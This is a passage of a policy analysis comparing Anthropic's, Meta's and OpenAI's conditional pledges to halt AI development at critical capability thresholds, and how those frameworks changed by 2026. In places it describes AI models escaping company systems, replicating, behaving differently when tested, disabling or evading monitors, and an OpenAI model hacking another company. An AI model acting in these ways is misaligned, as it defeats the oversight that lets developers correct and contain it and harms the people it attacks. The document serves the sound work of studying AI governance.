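Meta was inconsistent about whether the Critical threshold depends on mitigation. In its section on risk thresholds and in the appendix, a model is Critical if it uniquely enables a threat scenario, whether or not Meta can mitigate the risk. In Table 1 and the section on threat modeling, a model is Critical only if the mitigations are also inadequate.

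Under both versions, Meta has to stop for longer than its investigation only if both conditions are met. The difference between the definitions affects Sanders' claim that AI capabilities "HAVE reached a critical threshold". Evidence about a model's capabilities could prove that claim under the first definition but not under the second, because the second can place two equally capable models at different thresholds if one has weaker safeguards. Such evidence would not prove under either definition that Meta had to stop.

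Table 1 also includes the words "in the proposed deployment context", which are not in the sentence Sanders quoted. Meta distinguished three kinds of release. In a closed deployment, a model runs inside the company or in Meta's own products. In a limited release, a few trusted partners get access. In a full release, Meta publishes the model for anyone to use and modify. A risk that Meta cannot control after a full release may be manageable in a closed deployment, and Meta chooses which kind of release to propose. It can therefore often avoid having to stop by planning a narrower release.

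Meta's standard for successful mitigation is also vague. Meta aims to reduce the risk to "moderate levels", and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave its deployment standards only 10% because Meta had not defined "moderate".

### Three invented cases

A new Meta model might save several weeks of work for skilled hackers who already know how to break into a well-protected company. They could have managed without it, so the model does not uniquely enable their attack and Meta does not have to stop developing it. If the help is significant, Meta rates the model High and keeps it from outside users while continuing to train it. If other companies' models already help just as much, Meta can rate it Moderate and release it.

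The cost of the attack complicates this answer. Meta's cyberattack scenarios include conditions on cost or speed. An attack on a company, for example, must be either quick or much cheaper than hiring criminals on the black market. If only Meta's model makes the attack that cheap, the cheap attack would not occur without the model, even though the expensive one would. Meta would then have grounds to call the model Critical. The definition of "uniquely enabling" leaves open exactly how to make the comparison.

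In another hypothetical case, a model takes hours to find serious flaws in popular software that no person or other model could find in less than a month. Meta had planned to publish the model's weights, but anyone with the weights could remove its training to refuse harmful requests. Meta instead keeps the model inside the company, where a few security researchers use it to help repair the software. If Meta judges that this reduces the risk to a moderate level, it has mitigated the risk in the new deployment context. It may have to pause development while it makes the change, but it can then resume.

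In the final case, a model can guide an untrained group through making a known biological weapon, and every safeguard fails in testing. Keeping the model inside Meta would not remove the risk, because the company's security staff expect someone to steal the weights. Meta must pause and look for other barriers. If it finds that the group would still be unable to spread the agent, it can move the model to the High risk category and resume training. If it finds no such barrier, it cannot develop the model further until it has identified adequate mitigations. Of these cases, only this last outcome is the stop that a reader of Sanders' letter would expect.

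### How critics rated the framework in 2025

Critics generally credited Meta with writing down a stopping condition but disputed its value. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the nonprofit SaferAI scored Meta at 21% overall, fourth among the twelve companies and slightly above the median. Meta received 50% for its policy on halting development, and no company scored higher. SaferAI found that Meta had clearly committed to stopping if mitigations failed, but objected that the "uniquely enable" criterion measures a model's risk relative to existing capabilities instead of measuring the harm itself.

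SaferAI also gave Meta the highest score of the twelve companies, 41%, for working out how a model could lead to harm, because Meta was one of only two to publish concrete scenarios. SaferAI's scores, including Meta's 21%, cover only what a company wrote in its framework, not its conduct. SaferAI noted that AI Lab Watch, another project that scores AI companies, rated Meta at just 5%, and attributed the difference to the broader evidence that other assessments use, such as a company's output of safety research.

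Collman and colleagues likewise praised Meta for stating when it would halt, but considered the qualifications serious. They criticized Meta for preparing for tests that overstate a model's danger but not for tests that understate it. Table 1 supports their point. When a test suggests that a model is Critical, Meta reassesses the model and may lower the classification. The table has no equivalent step for a model that a test has wrongly cleared, although Meta typically repeats its evaluations near the end of training, which might catch some of these errors.

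The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model had to have "all" of the abilities needed for an attack, so one that helped with a single important step might escape the stricter measures. This fairly describes how a model reaches Critical, because Meta tests whether a model enables an attack only if it has all the necessary abilities. It is less fair as a criticism of the whole framework, because a model that greatly helps with one important step can still reach High, and Meta then cannot release it without further mitigation.

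### Who decides

Sanders' quotation does not include who assesses the risk, but the sentence just before it in the framework's section on thresholds defines a model as Critical "if we assess" that it would uniquely enable a threat scenario. Meta therefore made the pledge depend on its own judgment, which supports the narrow reading of the trigger. Nothing in the framework lets a senator, a regulator or an outside expert declare that a Meta model has reached Critical.

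Under the framework, research and product teams at Meta review the risks that remain after mitigation, with other reviewers if needed. "A leadership team" then asks for more testing, requires more mitigations or approves the release. Senior decision-makers also approve the final assessment of how much a model would help an attacker. Meta did not name these people or their positions, and it did not say who can order a stop in development.

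Meta set no numerical limits for its decision-makers to apply. It wrote that the science of evaluation was not yet good enough to provide them, so it would rely on expert discussion, with outside experts "where appropriate". It also had no fixed set of tests that applied to every model. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Meta 75% for describing how it decides whether to proceed, but only 15% for governance overall. Meta scored zero on whether it had an executive responsible for overseeing risk management, and zero on internal audits.

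Meta planned to keep publishing research papers and model cards, which summarize a model's abilities and limits, but it did not promise to announce that a model had reached Critical or that it had stopped developing one. Meta could pause a model, find another barrier and lower the model's rating to High without telling the public, except that it would have to add the new scenario to its framework.

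## OpenAI's 2025 pledge to halt development at the Critical threshold

Sanders' sentence about OpenAI quotes only four of the company's words, "halt further development" and "critical", and paraphrases the rest. Sanders wrote that OpenAI would halt until strong safeguards "were in place". His source, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a different condition for ending the halt. In its table of thresholds, OpenAI wrote that it would stop until it had "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

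OpenAI's framework has one rule on halting development and a separate rule requiring adequate safeguards during development. Sanders combined the two.

### "Specified" and "in place"

Specifying a safeguard means writing down what it must achieve. To take an invented example, OpenAI might require that only ten named employees handle a Critical model's weights, that the model run on computers with no internet connection, and that a monitoring system catch 99 of every 100 attempts to misuse it. A small group could agree on a list like this within weeks, but building the isolated computers and the monitor could take many months, and the monitor might never catch more than 90 of every 100 attempts. Under the rule in the table, OpenAI could end the halt once it had finished the list, whereas under Sanders' paraphrase it would have to wait until the monitor worked.

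The wording is slightly ambiguous, because "until we have specified safeguards" could also mean "until we possess certain safeguards", which would be close to what Sanders wrote. The cybersecurity entry counts against that reading. There OpenAI added the word "standards", making the phrase "safeguards and security controls standards", and a standard is something a company writes.

In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet written a Critical standard. The appendix of example safeguards in its Preparedness Framework covers only High, the threshold below Critical. If an OpenAI model had reached Critical then, the halt would have begun at once. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) pointed out this gap and called the High standard "super vague". At High, OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that they would.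 OpenAI could quickly write a similarly vague standard for Critical.

Under the second rule, a model that reaches Critical must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This rule appears in several places, including the introduction and the section on safeguards. OpenAI also required extra safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach Critical, so this rule can apply earlier than the halt. If OpenAI lacks adequate safeguards for some piece of development, continuing that piece would break the rule, although OpenAI did not use the word "halt" here.

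| After a model reaches Critical | Halt rule | Safeguards rule | Sanders' paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not written a Critical standard | Development halts | Work without adequate safeguards must stop | Development halts |
| The standard exists, but the safeguards are not ready | The halt ends | Work without adequate safeguards must stop | Development halts |
| The safeguards are adequate for some of the work | The halt ends | Protected work continues and the rest waits | Development halts, on a strict reading |
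| The safeguards are adequate for all of the work | The halt ends | Work continues | Development continues |

Sanders reaches the right result when the safeguards are not ready at all, although the halt rule alone would not produce it. His paraphrase overstates the pledge when OpenAI can protect some of its work. In August 2026, OpenAI applied the framework selectively, pausing only the activities with its Astra model that fell short of new security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

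Axios and OpenAI described the framework much as Sanders did. Three days before his letter, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards in place. OpenAI later wrote in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment". These descriptions do not indicate that the halt itself depended on a written standard.

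OpenAI also put the halt rule in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which is weaker language than Anthropic's "commit". OpenAI did not say what it would stop developing, but the surrounding passages concern individual models, so the rule, like Meta's, most naturally covers only the model that reached Critical.

### Three separate thresholds

OpenAI set High and Critical thresholds in three areas, which it calls Tracked Categories.

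| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to laboratory equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal |
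| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, which OpenAI would recognize either by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

In general, a High model makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a Critical model opens a new route "with no ready precedent". OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology, a model that helps a novice make a known agent would be High, while one that helps an expert design a new agent as deadly and contagious as the worst known ones would be Critical. OpenAI estimated that such a new agent could kill millions.

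The halt rule applies only at the Critical threshold. OpenAI may continue to train a model at the High threshold if it has appropriate security, and may release the model once the safeguards are adequate.

The rule applies to each category separately, so it covers a model that reaches Critical in cybersecurity even if the model is useless for biology. This helps Sanders, who would need only one OpenAI model at Critical in one category. But he could not combine evidence from different categories. The new viruses in his letter bear on the biology threshold and the hacking incident on the cybersecurity threshold, and a model that came close to both without reaching either would not be Critical. He also named neither a category nor a model, and OpenAI's pledge applies only when a specific model reaches Critical in a specific category.

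Critics argued that some of the thresholds were too high to give useful warning. AI Lab Watch thought the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded "extremely high". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), objected most to the measure of research speed. OpenAI's example of a generation of progress was the step from its o1 model to its o3 model, and at five times the 2024 speed that step would take about four weeks. Mowshowitz calculated that by the time OpenAI had observed that pace for several months, it would be at least three generations further on. OpenAI labeled this measure a "lagging indicator" and paired it with an earlier one, the superhuman research agent. Mowshowitz acknowledged that the lagging one was a backstop, but he thought the earlier one was also too high.

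### Who decides that a model is Critical

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests that have preset warning scores. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. OpenAI wrote that the finding also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so test scores alone do not determine it.

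The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI Leadership, the framework's term for the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. It appoints the group's members and chair, and it can decide without the group. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions and can demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

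As with Meta, outsiders have no part in the decision, but OpenAI's wording is slightly more favorable to Sanders. The safeguards rule applies if a model "reaches" the threshold and doesn't mention an assessment, which fits the wider reading of the trigger. On that reading, OpenAI could be in breach without having determined that a model had reached the threshold.

The testing schedule weakens OpenAI's pledge to halt development. OpenAI promised to test every model covered by the framework before deployment, but it would test a version during development only if its forecasts and threat models suggested that the model might pose a severe risk by then. If those forecasts were too low, a model could cross the Critical threshold in training, and OpenAI would not find out until it prepared the model for release. OpenAI also ordinarily exempted fine-tuned versions of models below the High threshold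 from additional safety measures. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

OpenAI promised to publish its results for "major deployments", but it made no similar promise about models it stopped developing. The public might therefore never learn that OpenAI had applied the halt rule.

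The most sweeping criticism came from Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They examined the framework using affordance theory, which studies which actions an object allows and how strongly it encourages them. They sorted the framework's provisions from those that allow an action to those that demand it, and concluded that OpenAI requested some safety measures but demanded none. Their two main reasons were that the chief executive can bypass the Safety Advisory Group and that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". The first reason is specific to how OpenAI makes decisions, but the second would apply to any voluntary policy, including Anthropic's and Meta's, so it does little to show whether OpenAI's pledge was weaker than theirs.

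Coggins and colleagues also doubted that the board would be an effective check, because its public attempt to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, accountable in 2023 had failed. Mowshowitz made the same point and concluded that every decision under the framework was Altman's. That goes too far, since the board has the formal power to overrule him, but in practice the pledge depends on the board's willingness to do so when stopping would badly hurt the company.

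### The exception for a rival's unsafe model

Sanders' paraphrase leaves out an exception. Another developer might build or release a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may change the level of safeguards it requires in the same capability area, on three conditions:

1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
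2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the blog post introducing the new version, OpenAI described the exception as a response to a rival's "high-risk system". In the framework itself, the exception also covers Critical models. Goldman and Kahn accordingly reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model at Critical if a rival had already released a similar one.

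The exception lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires, which would make a Critical standard easier to write and meet. It does not cancel the halt, but a halt could end sooner because of what another company had done.

OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If anyone can download a model that breaks into well-protected systems, criminals will use that one, and strict limits on OpenAI's equivalent will protect fewer people. This reasoning works best for misuse after a release. During development, safeguards also have to stop a model from taking harmful actions on its own, as the OpenAI model did when it hacked another company. A rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's model any less likely to do that. If OpenAI applied the first condition strictly, it could hardly relax those protections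 and still meet it.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the exception pointed to a race to the bottom and showed that nothing the company said about safety was "carved in stone". AI Lab Watch also distrusted OpenAI but called the section good, because a promise to admit weaker safeguards publicly was better than no promise, and the exception might make such an admission less damaging. Mowshowitz thought the exception created a useful incentive, because OpenAI would be drawing attention to a competitor's recklessness. But he worried that two companies could each claim to be the more careful one, and suggested that a trusted third party make the comparison.

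Anthropic had taken the opposite position in 2023, when it refused to count other companies' language models as a reason to move a model down a safety level. OpenAI's pledge is the easier of the two to loosen when a competitor behaves badly.

### The 2023 version

Sanders' paraphrase, including the words "in place", fits an older OpenAI rule better than the 2025 rule, from which he took the words "halt further development". In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on December 18, 2023, OpenAI committed to having "sufficient mitigations in place" by the time a model reached Critical. It would develop a model further only if the risk remaining after mitigation was High or lower.

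| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule on stopping applies | A model reaches Critical, or OpenAI forecasts that it will | A model reaches Critical |
| What lets development continue | Mitigations in place that reduce the risk to High or lower | A specified Critical standard and, under the separate rule, adequate safeguards |
| Safety work during a halt | Allowed | Not mentioned |
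| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it is warranted |
| Exception for a rival's unsafe model | None | Allowed on three conditions |

OpenAI illustrated the 2023 rule with a hypothetical cybersecurity case. Its staff discover a better way of prompting models and calculate that a model still in training will reach Critical within six months. They ask for an urgent review, and the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive accept the forecast. OpenAI then stops training the model before it reaches Critical, waits until mitigations can keep the risk at High or lower, and strengthens its security against theft. Outside auditors confirm that the mitigations work before OpenAI continues training to the point where the model would become Critical.

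Mowshowitz wrote that the 2025 version should also require pauses before a model reached Critical. OpenAI kept part of this idea. It promised to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, and it required extra safeguards for models that it forecast would become Critical. But it pledged to halt development only when a model reached the Critical threshold. Mowshowitz called the new treatment of High and Critical models "a rather large retreat".

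The 2023 version was not stricter in every way. OpenAI described pausing as a "last resort", though a potentially necessary one. The rule required safeguards to be in place, but OpenAI planned to measure the remaining risk by repeating its capability tests on the model with those safeguards switched on. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests does badly on such a test, even if a determined user could easily get around the refusals. In 2025 OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with separate tests of each safeguard, a change that AI Lab Watch welcomed.

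OpenAI also changed what counted as Critical. In 2023, a model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit flaws "across all software projects" or carry out new kinds of attack given a broad goal. In 2025, OpenAI lowered the first requirement to flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It raised the threshold in biology and chemistry, where enabling anyone at all to create a known threat was no longer enough to make a model Critical.

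The change most relevant to Sanders' letter is that the 2025 version covers loss of control, his main worry, less directly than the 2023 version, which he did not quote. In 2023 a model was Critical if it could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems past the security then in use, or if it could survive and replicate in the outside world with minimal instruction. In 2025 OpenAI moved survival and replication into a list of research topics that have no High or Critical threshold, because it thought it did not yet understand those threats well enough. It described making the topic a Tracked Category as only a "potential response" if a model could survive, replicate and resist shutdown in ways that caused severe harm. A model that escapes can still count as Critical under the 2025 version, but only through its skill at hacking or at AI research.

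### The update OpenAI expected to make

OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that it had no Critical models and expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". It evidently regarded the rules for Critical as unfinished, and the obvious purpose of an update would be to write the missing Critical standard. OpenAI would then have met the halt rule's condition in advance, and the rule would never have had to stop development.

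This was an expectation, not a promise, and OpenAI did not limit what an update could change. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and leadership decides on them, as with decisions about models. So the people the pledge would oblige to stop could also rewrite it as a model neared the Critical threshold. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn in April 2025 that she was concerned about this kind of "moving the goalposts". She thought it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models approached them.

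If Mowshowitz is right, writing the standard would also be harder than the framework suggests. He knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate for a Critical model, and he wanted OpenAI to say so if it agreed. A company that knew of no adequate safeguards could still specify a standard, but it could not yet meet an honest one. The safeguards rule would then keep development halted until adequate safeguards existed.

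OpenAI had already found that Astra might be at the Critical threshold when it announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had expected these events to happen in the opposite order.

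## Whether the pledges were still in force

Of the three documents Sanders quoted, only OpenAI's still applied on August 10, 2026. Anthropic had replaced its 2023 policy in October 2024 and completely rewritten the replacement in February 2026. Meta had published a second version of its framework by early May 2026. Sanders gave the year of each quotation but did not say that Anthropic and Meta had replaced the documents he quoted.

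| Company | Version Sanders quoted | Version in force on August 10, 2026 | What had happened to the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 (September 2023) | 3.3 (May 2026) or later | Anthropic had withdrawn the general promise and kept two narrower ones that depend on its competitors |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | Meta had deleted "stop development" but still set conditions for continuing |
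| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | The same | Unchanged, though OpenAI announced a rewrite eight days later |

### Anthropic's pause rule under version 2

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on October 15, 2024. It stopped using safety levels to classify models and used them only for sets of safeguards. It also listed dangerous abilities, called Capability Thresholds, and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic described this in its changelog as a more flexible approach that kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

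The commitment did survive, with an extra step before any pause. Anthropic set out the procedure in version 2.2 for a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards the company could not put in place immediately:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. They might move the model's weights to an isolated network, for example.
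2. If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights.
3. Anthropic would not train another model of equal or greater ability until it had ASL-3 security. It would compare models during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and pause if the new one caught up.

Anthropic thought it would rarely need the second step. Its changelog lists no change to the procedure in versions 2.1 and 2.2, so some form of pause rule seems to have applied from September 2023 until February 2026.

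Version 2.0 removed the trigger closest to Sanders' worry about losing control. In 2023, early signs that a model could copy itself and keep running without human help required ASL-3 measures. Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation, because it had come to believe that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not need ASL-3 protection. After October 2024, a Claude model with that level of ability would not have required a pause for that reason alone.

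By version 2.2, Anthropic's policy also allowed it to weaken its safeguards in response to competitors. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In 2023 Anthropic had refused to count competitors' models as a reason to relax its rules, but by 2025 its position was close to OpenAI's.

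### What Anthropic promised on its own in version 3

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic revised it three times that spring. Version 3.3, dated May 26, was the latest on Anthropic's list at the start of July. According to its notes, the last two revisions gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and adjusted some reporting rules and terms. The rules on pausing do not appear in the notes, so the text of version 3.1 is a good guide to what applied in August.

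Anthropic now separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| Ability or use | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
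| Significantly helps expert teams to make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security strong enough to resist them |
| Has enough access and independence inside an organization to sabotage it in ways that could lead to a global catastrophe | Report on the models' abilities, their behavior and the monitoring of them | Make a strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
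| Automates research in important fields, above all AI research | Run ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development, test models' alignment, and publish the results for outside review | Make a strong argument that neither top-tier states nor the company's own insiders could use the model for a catastrophe, and that it is unlikely to cause one itself |

Most of the 2023 pledge is no longer binding, as a comparison of the second and third columns shows. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress required at least enough security to prevent theft by states. Anthropic expected to require the same security for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons program. Version 3 only recommends this level of security. Anthropic can therefore train a model with these abilities while its security is still too weak to stop a state. The earlier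 policy would have allowed this only with an equivalent interim measure.

Anthropic's firmest promises in version 3 are about disclosure. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report on all its publicly available models and some it uses only internally. In each report, it must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, discuss whether it has crossed any thresholds and met the matching recommendations, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the assessment. An outside expert must also review the report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and redactions keep the public from judging Anthropic's conclusions.

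Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its goals for security and other safety work. The company says these goals "are not hard commitments". It can miss a goal without breaking the policy as long as it reports the failure, and it has promised to try not to lower a goal simply because it could not reach it.

If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and goes ahead partly because other companies' models would create that risk anyway, the policy requires it to compare its safeguards with theirs and report what it did to encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major role, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. In 2023 the Trust had only a right to be consulted on changes to the policy. Its approval could now be a real check on a decision to continue, although it cannot force Anthropic to follow the industry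 recommendations.

### The delays that depend on competitors

Version 3 still contains two promises to delay development, but both apply only to a "highly capable" model. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is at least twice as fast as it would otherwise be and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and algorithms together normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, so two years' progress in one year would be an 81-fold improvement.

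| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed those competitors' protection, and delay as needed until it does |
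| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These promises do not cover the situation Sanders described, in which several companies race each other with inadequate safeguards. Suppose Anthropic and one competitor are both about to build a model that can replace their researchers, and the competitor's safeguards are poor. Anthropic would not have to delay, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. It would have to explain its decision in a Risk Report and may need the approval of the board and the Trust.

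A model that could help terrorists build a weapon but could not automate research would not count as highly capable. Anthropic says it will keep ASL-3 protections for such a model, but it no longer promises to stop training if those protections fail.

The first promise also weakens the longer Anthropic delays, because its competitors have more time to catch up and the promise lapses once Anthropic loses its lead.

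Version 3.1, published on April 2, added that Anthropic remains free to pause "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate", even where the policy does not require it. It goes slightly further by saying that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in cases the promises do not cover. Anthropic called this a clarification. The company could already pause without the policy's permission, and the new text does not commit it to doing so. The statement that it is free to pause is useful mainly for correcting anyone who might think version 3 prevents Anthropic from stopping.

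### Anthropic's reasons and the case against them

Anthropic explained the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the overall danger from AI depends on several developers. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. It also said that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid, and that it could not yet specify in detail which tests or protections those models would need.

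The argument about competitors has some merit, because a pause by one company prevents less harm if criminals can get the same help from another company's model. And if Anthropic's leaders had concluded that they would never pause alone, keeping the old promise would have misled the public more than withdrawing it did.

But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it warned of a "race to the bottom" and limited its emergency exception to extreme cases. Version 2.2 also allowed it to lower its safeguards in response to a specific, dangerous rival. Before version 3, Anthropic needed a reason to relax its safeguards, whereas now it must delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors. It expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether one of the situations applies. That uncertainty now mostly favors continuing, rather than keeping the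 safeguards as it did before.

Every leading company can also make the same argument by pointing to the others. Holden Karnofsky had hoped that conditional pledges would make companies compete on safeguards, but a pledge that depends on what competitors do gives them less reason to adopt safeguards first. The argument is weakest for accidents inside a company, because if a Claude model breaks out of a test and attacks someone's computers, a competitor's carelessness doesn't reduce the harm to the victim.

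There is little evidence that Anthropic had a bad motive for the rewrite, though the timing looks suspicious. On February 10, two weeks earlier, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the work of an entry-level researcher, the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would not by itself have required a pause. It would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic said it already had, and a written case about the risk of misaligned models. The higher threshold required security against states. So Anthropic dropped the stricter rule as its models were getting closer to the point where it would apply, but no pause appears to have been due that month.

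### Meta's 2026 framework

Meta's most obvious change was to the sentence Sanders quoted. The Advanced AI Scaling Framework kept the condition but replaced "stop development" with only a commitment to "implement the measures outlined in Table 1," a table Meta had also changed.

| | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Label for the response at Critical | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
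| How a model reaches Critical | It uniquely enables an attack on Meta's list | Continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to any scenario on the list, or releasing it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| When development may continue | Meta has identified adequate mitigations, or has found another barrier to the catastrophe and lowered the model's rating | Risks are "within acceptable levels" (table); Meta has finished its risk assessments and has validated safeguards in place (text) |
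| Loss of control | Not on the list | Two outcomes, with four scenarios |
| Who decides | A leadership team that Meta did not name | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

The text below the table shows that Meta had not abandoned its pledge, although the new label alone might suggest it had. Meta will continue developing a Critical model only if it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. In 2025 it needed only to have "identified" adequate mitigations. Meta says work may have to stop because keeping such a model secure means restricting access to its weights so tightly that a normal development team could not work on it.

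The wider trigger also closes a gap in the 2025 version. Suppose a model still in training could give a terrorist group substantial help with a biological weapon if someone stole it, and another company's model offers the same help. Under the 2025 version, Meta could have argued that its model did not "uniquely" enable the attack and so was not Critical. Under the 2026 framework, the other model does not affect this part of the test, because a substantial contribution during development is enough.

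The addition of loss of control matters even more for Sanders' letter. Meta defines it as a situation in which people lose, and cannot feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system that could significantly affect the real world. Instead of trying to list every disaster that might follow, Meta looks for failures of the controls that are supposed to prevent one. It covers two of them:

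- **Losing the ability to test a model's safety before release.** New abilities might appear faster than the company can evaluate them, or a model might consistently behave differently in tests than in use.
- **Losing the ability to monitor a model while it runs.** The model might disable its monitors, or change its behavior to avoid them.

Meta can now rate a model Critical for evading oversight inside the company, even if the model doesn't help a human attacker. Sanders quoted the older document, which did not cover that danger.

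Meta also made its rules easier to check. For example, it gives models simple hacking puzzles and ten tries at each. A model that solves at least 75% of the puzzles in any category is provisionally rated High until Meta has tested it on realistic attacks. If it then breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, the rating can become final. Before releasing a model with dangerous biological knowledge, Meta might require it to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on one set of risky questions. When testers use typical tricks to get around its safeguards, the minimum drops to 40%, which still lets many attempts succeed. But Meta set no number for a Critical rating in cybersecurity, so the rating that could stop development still depends on the company's own judgment.

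The new framework is weaker than the old one in places. Meta does not define "acceptable levels" in the table, and it still limits security for Critical models to what is "commercially practicable". Meta can remove outcomes or scenarios from the list if it decides they no longer meet its criteria. Its own engineers would also read "Develop with Mitigations" quite differently from "Stop development", regardless of the text beneath it. On balance, though, Meta's conditional promise to stop was still in force in August, and it covered more situations than the version Sanders quoted.

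### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI was using its April 2025 Preparedness Framework both before and after Sanders wrote. In May, in a separate document about its legal obligations, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks. On August 7, it announced that, under the framework, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it determined that the model had met the Critical threshold and linked to its April 2025 announcement of the framework.

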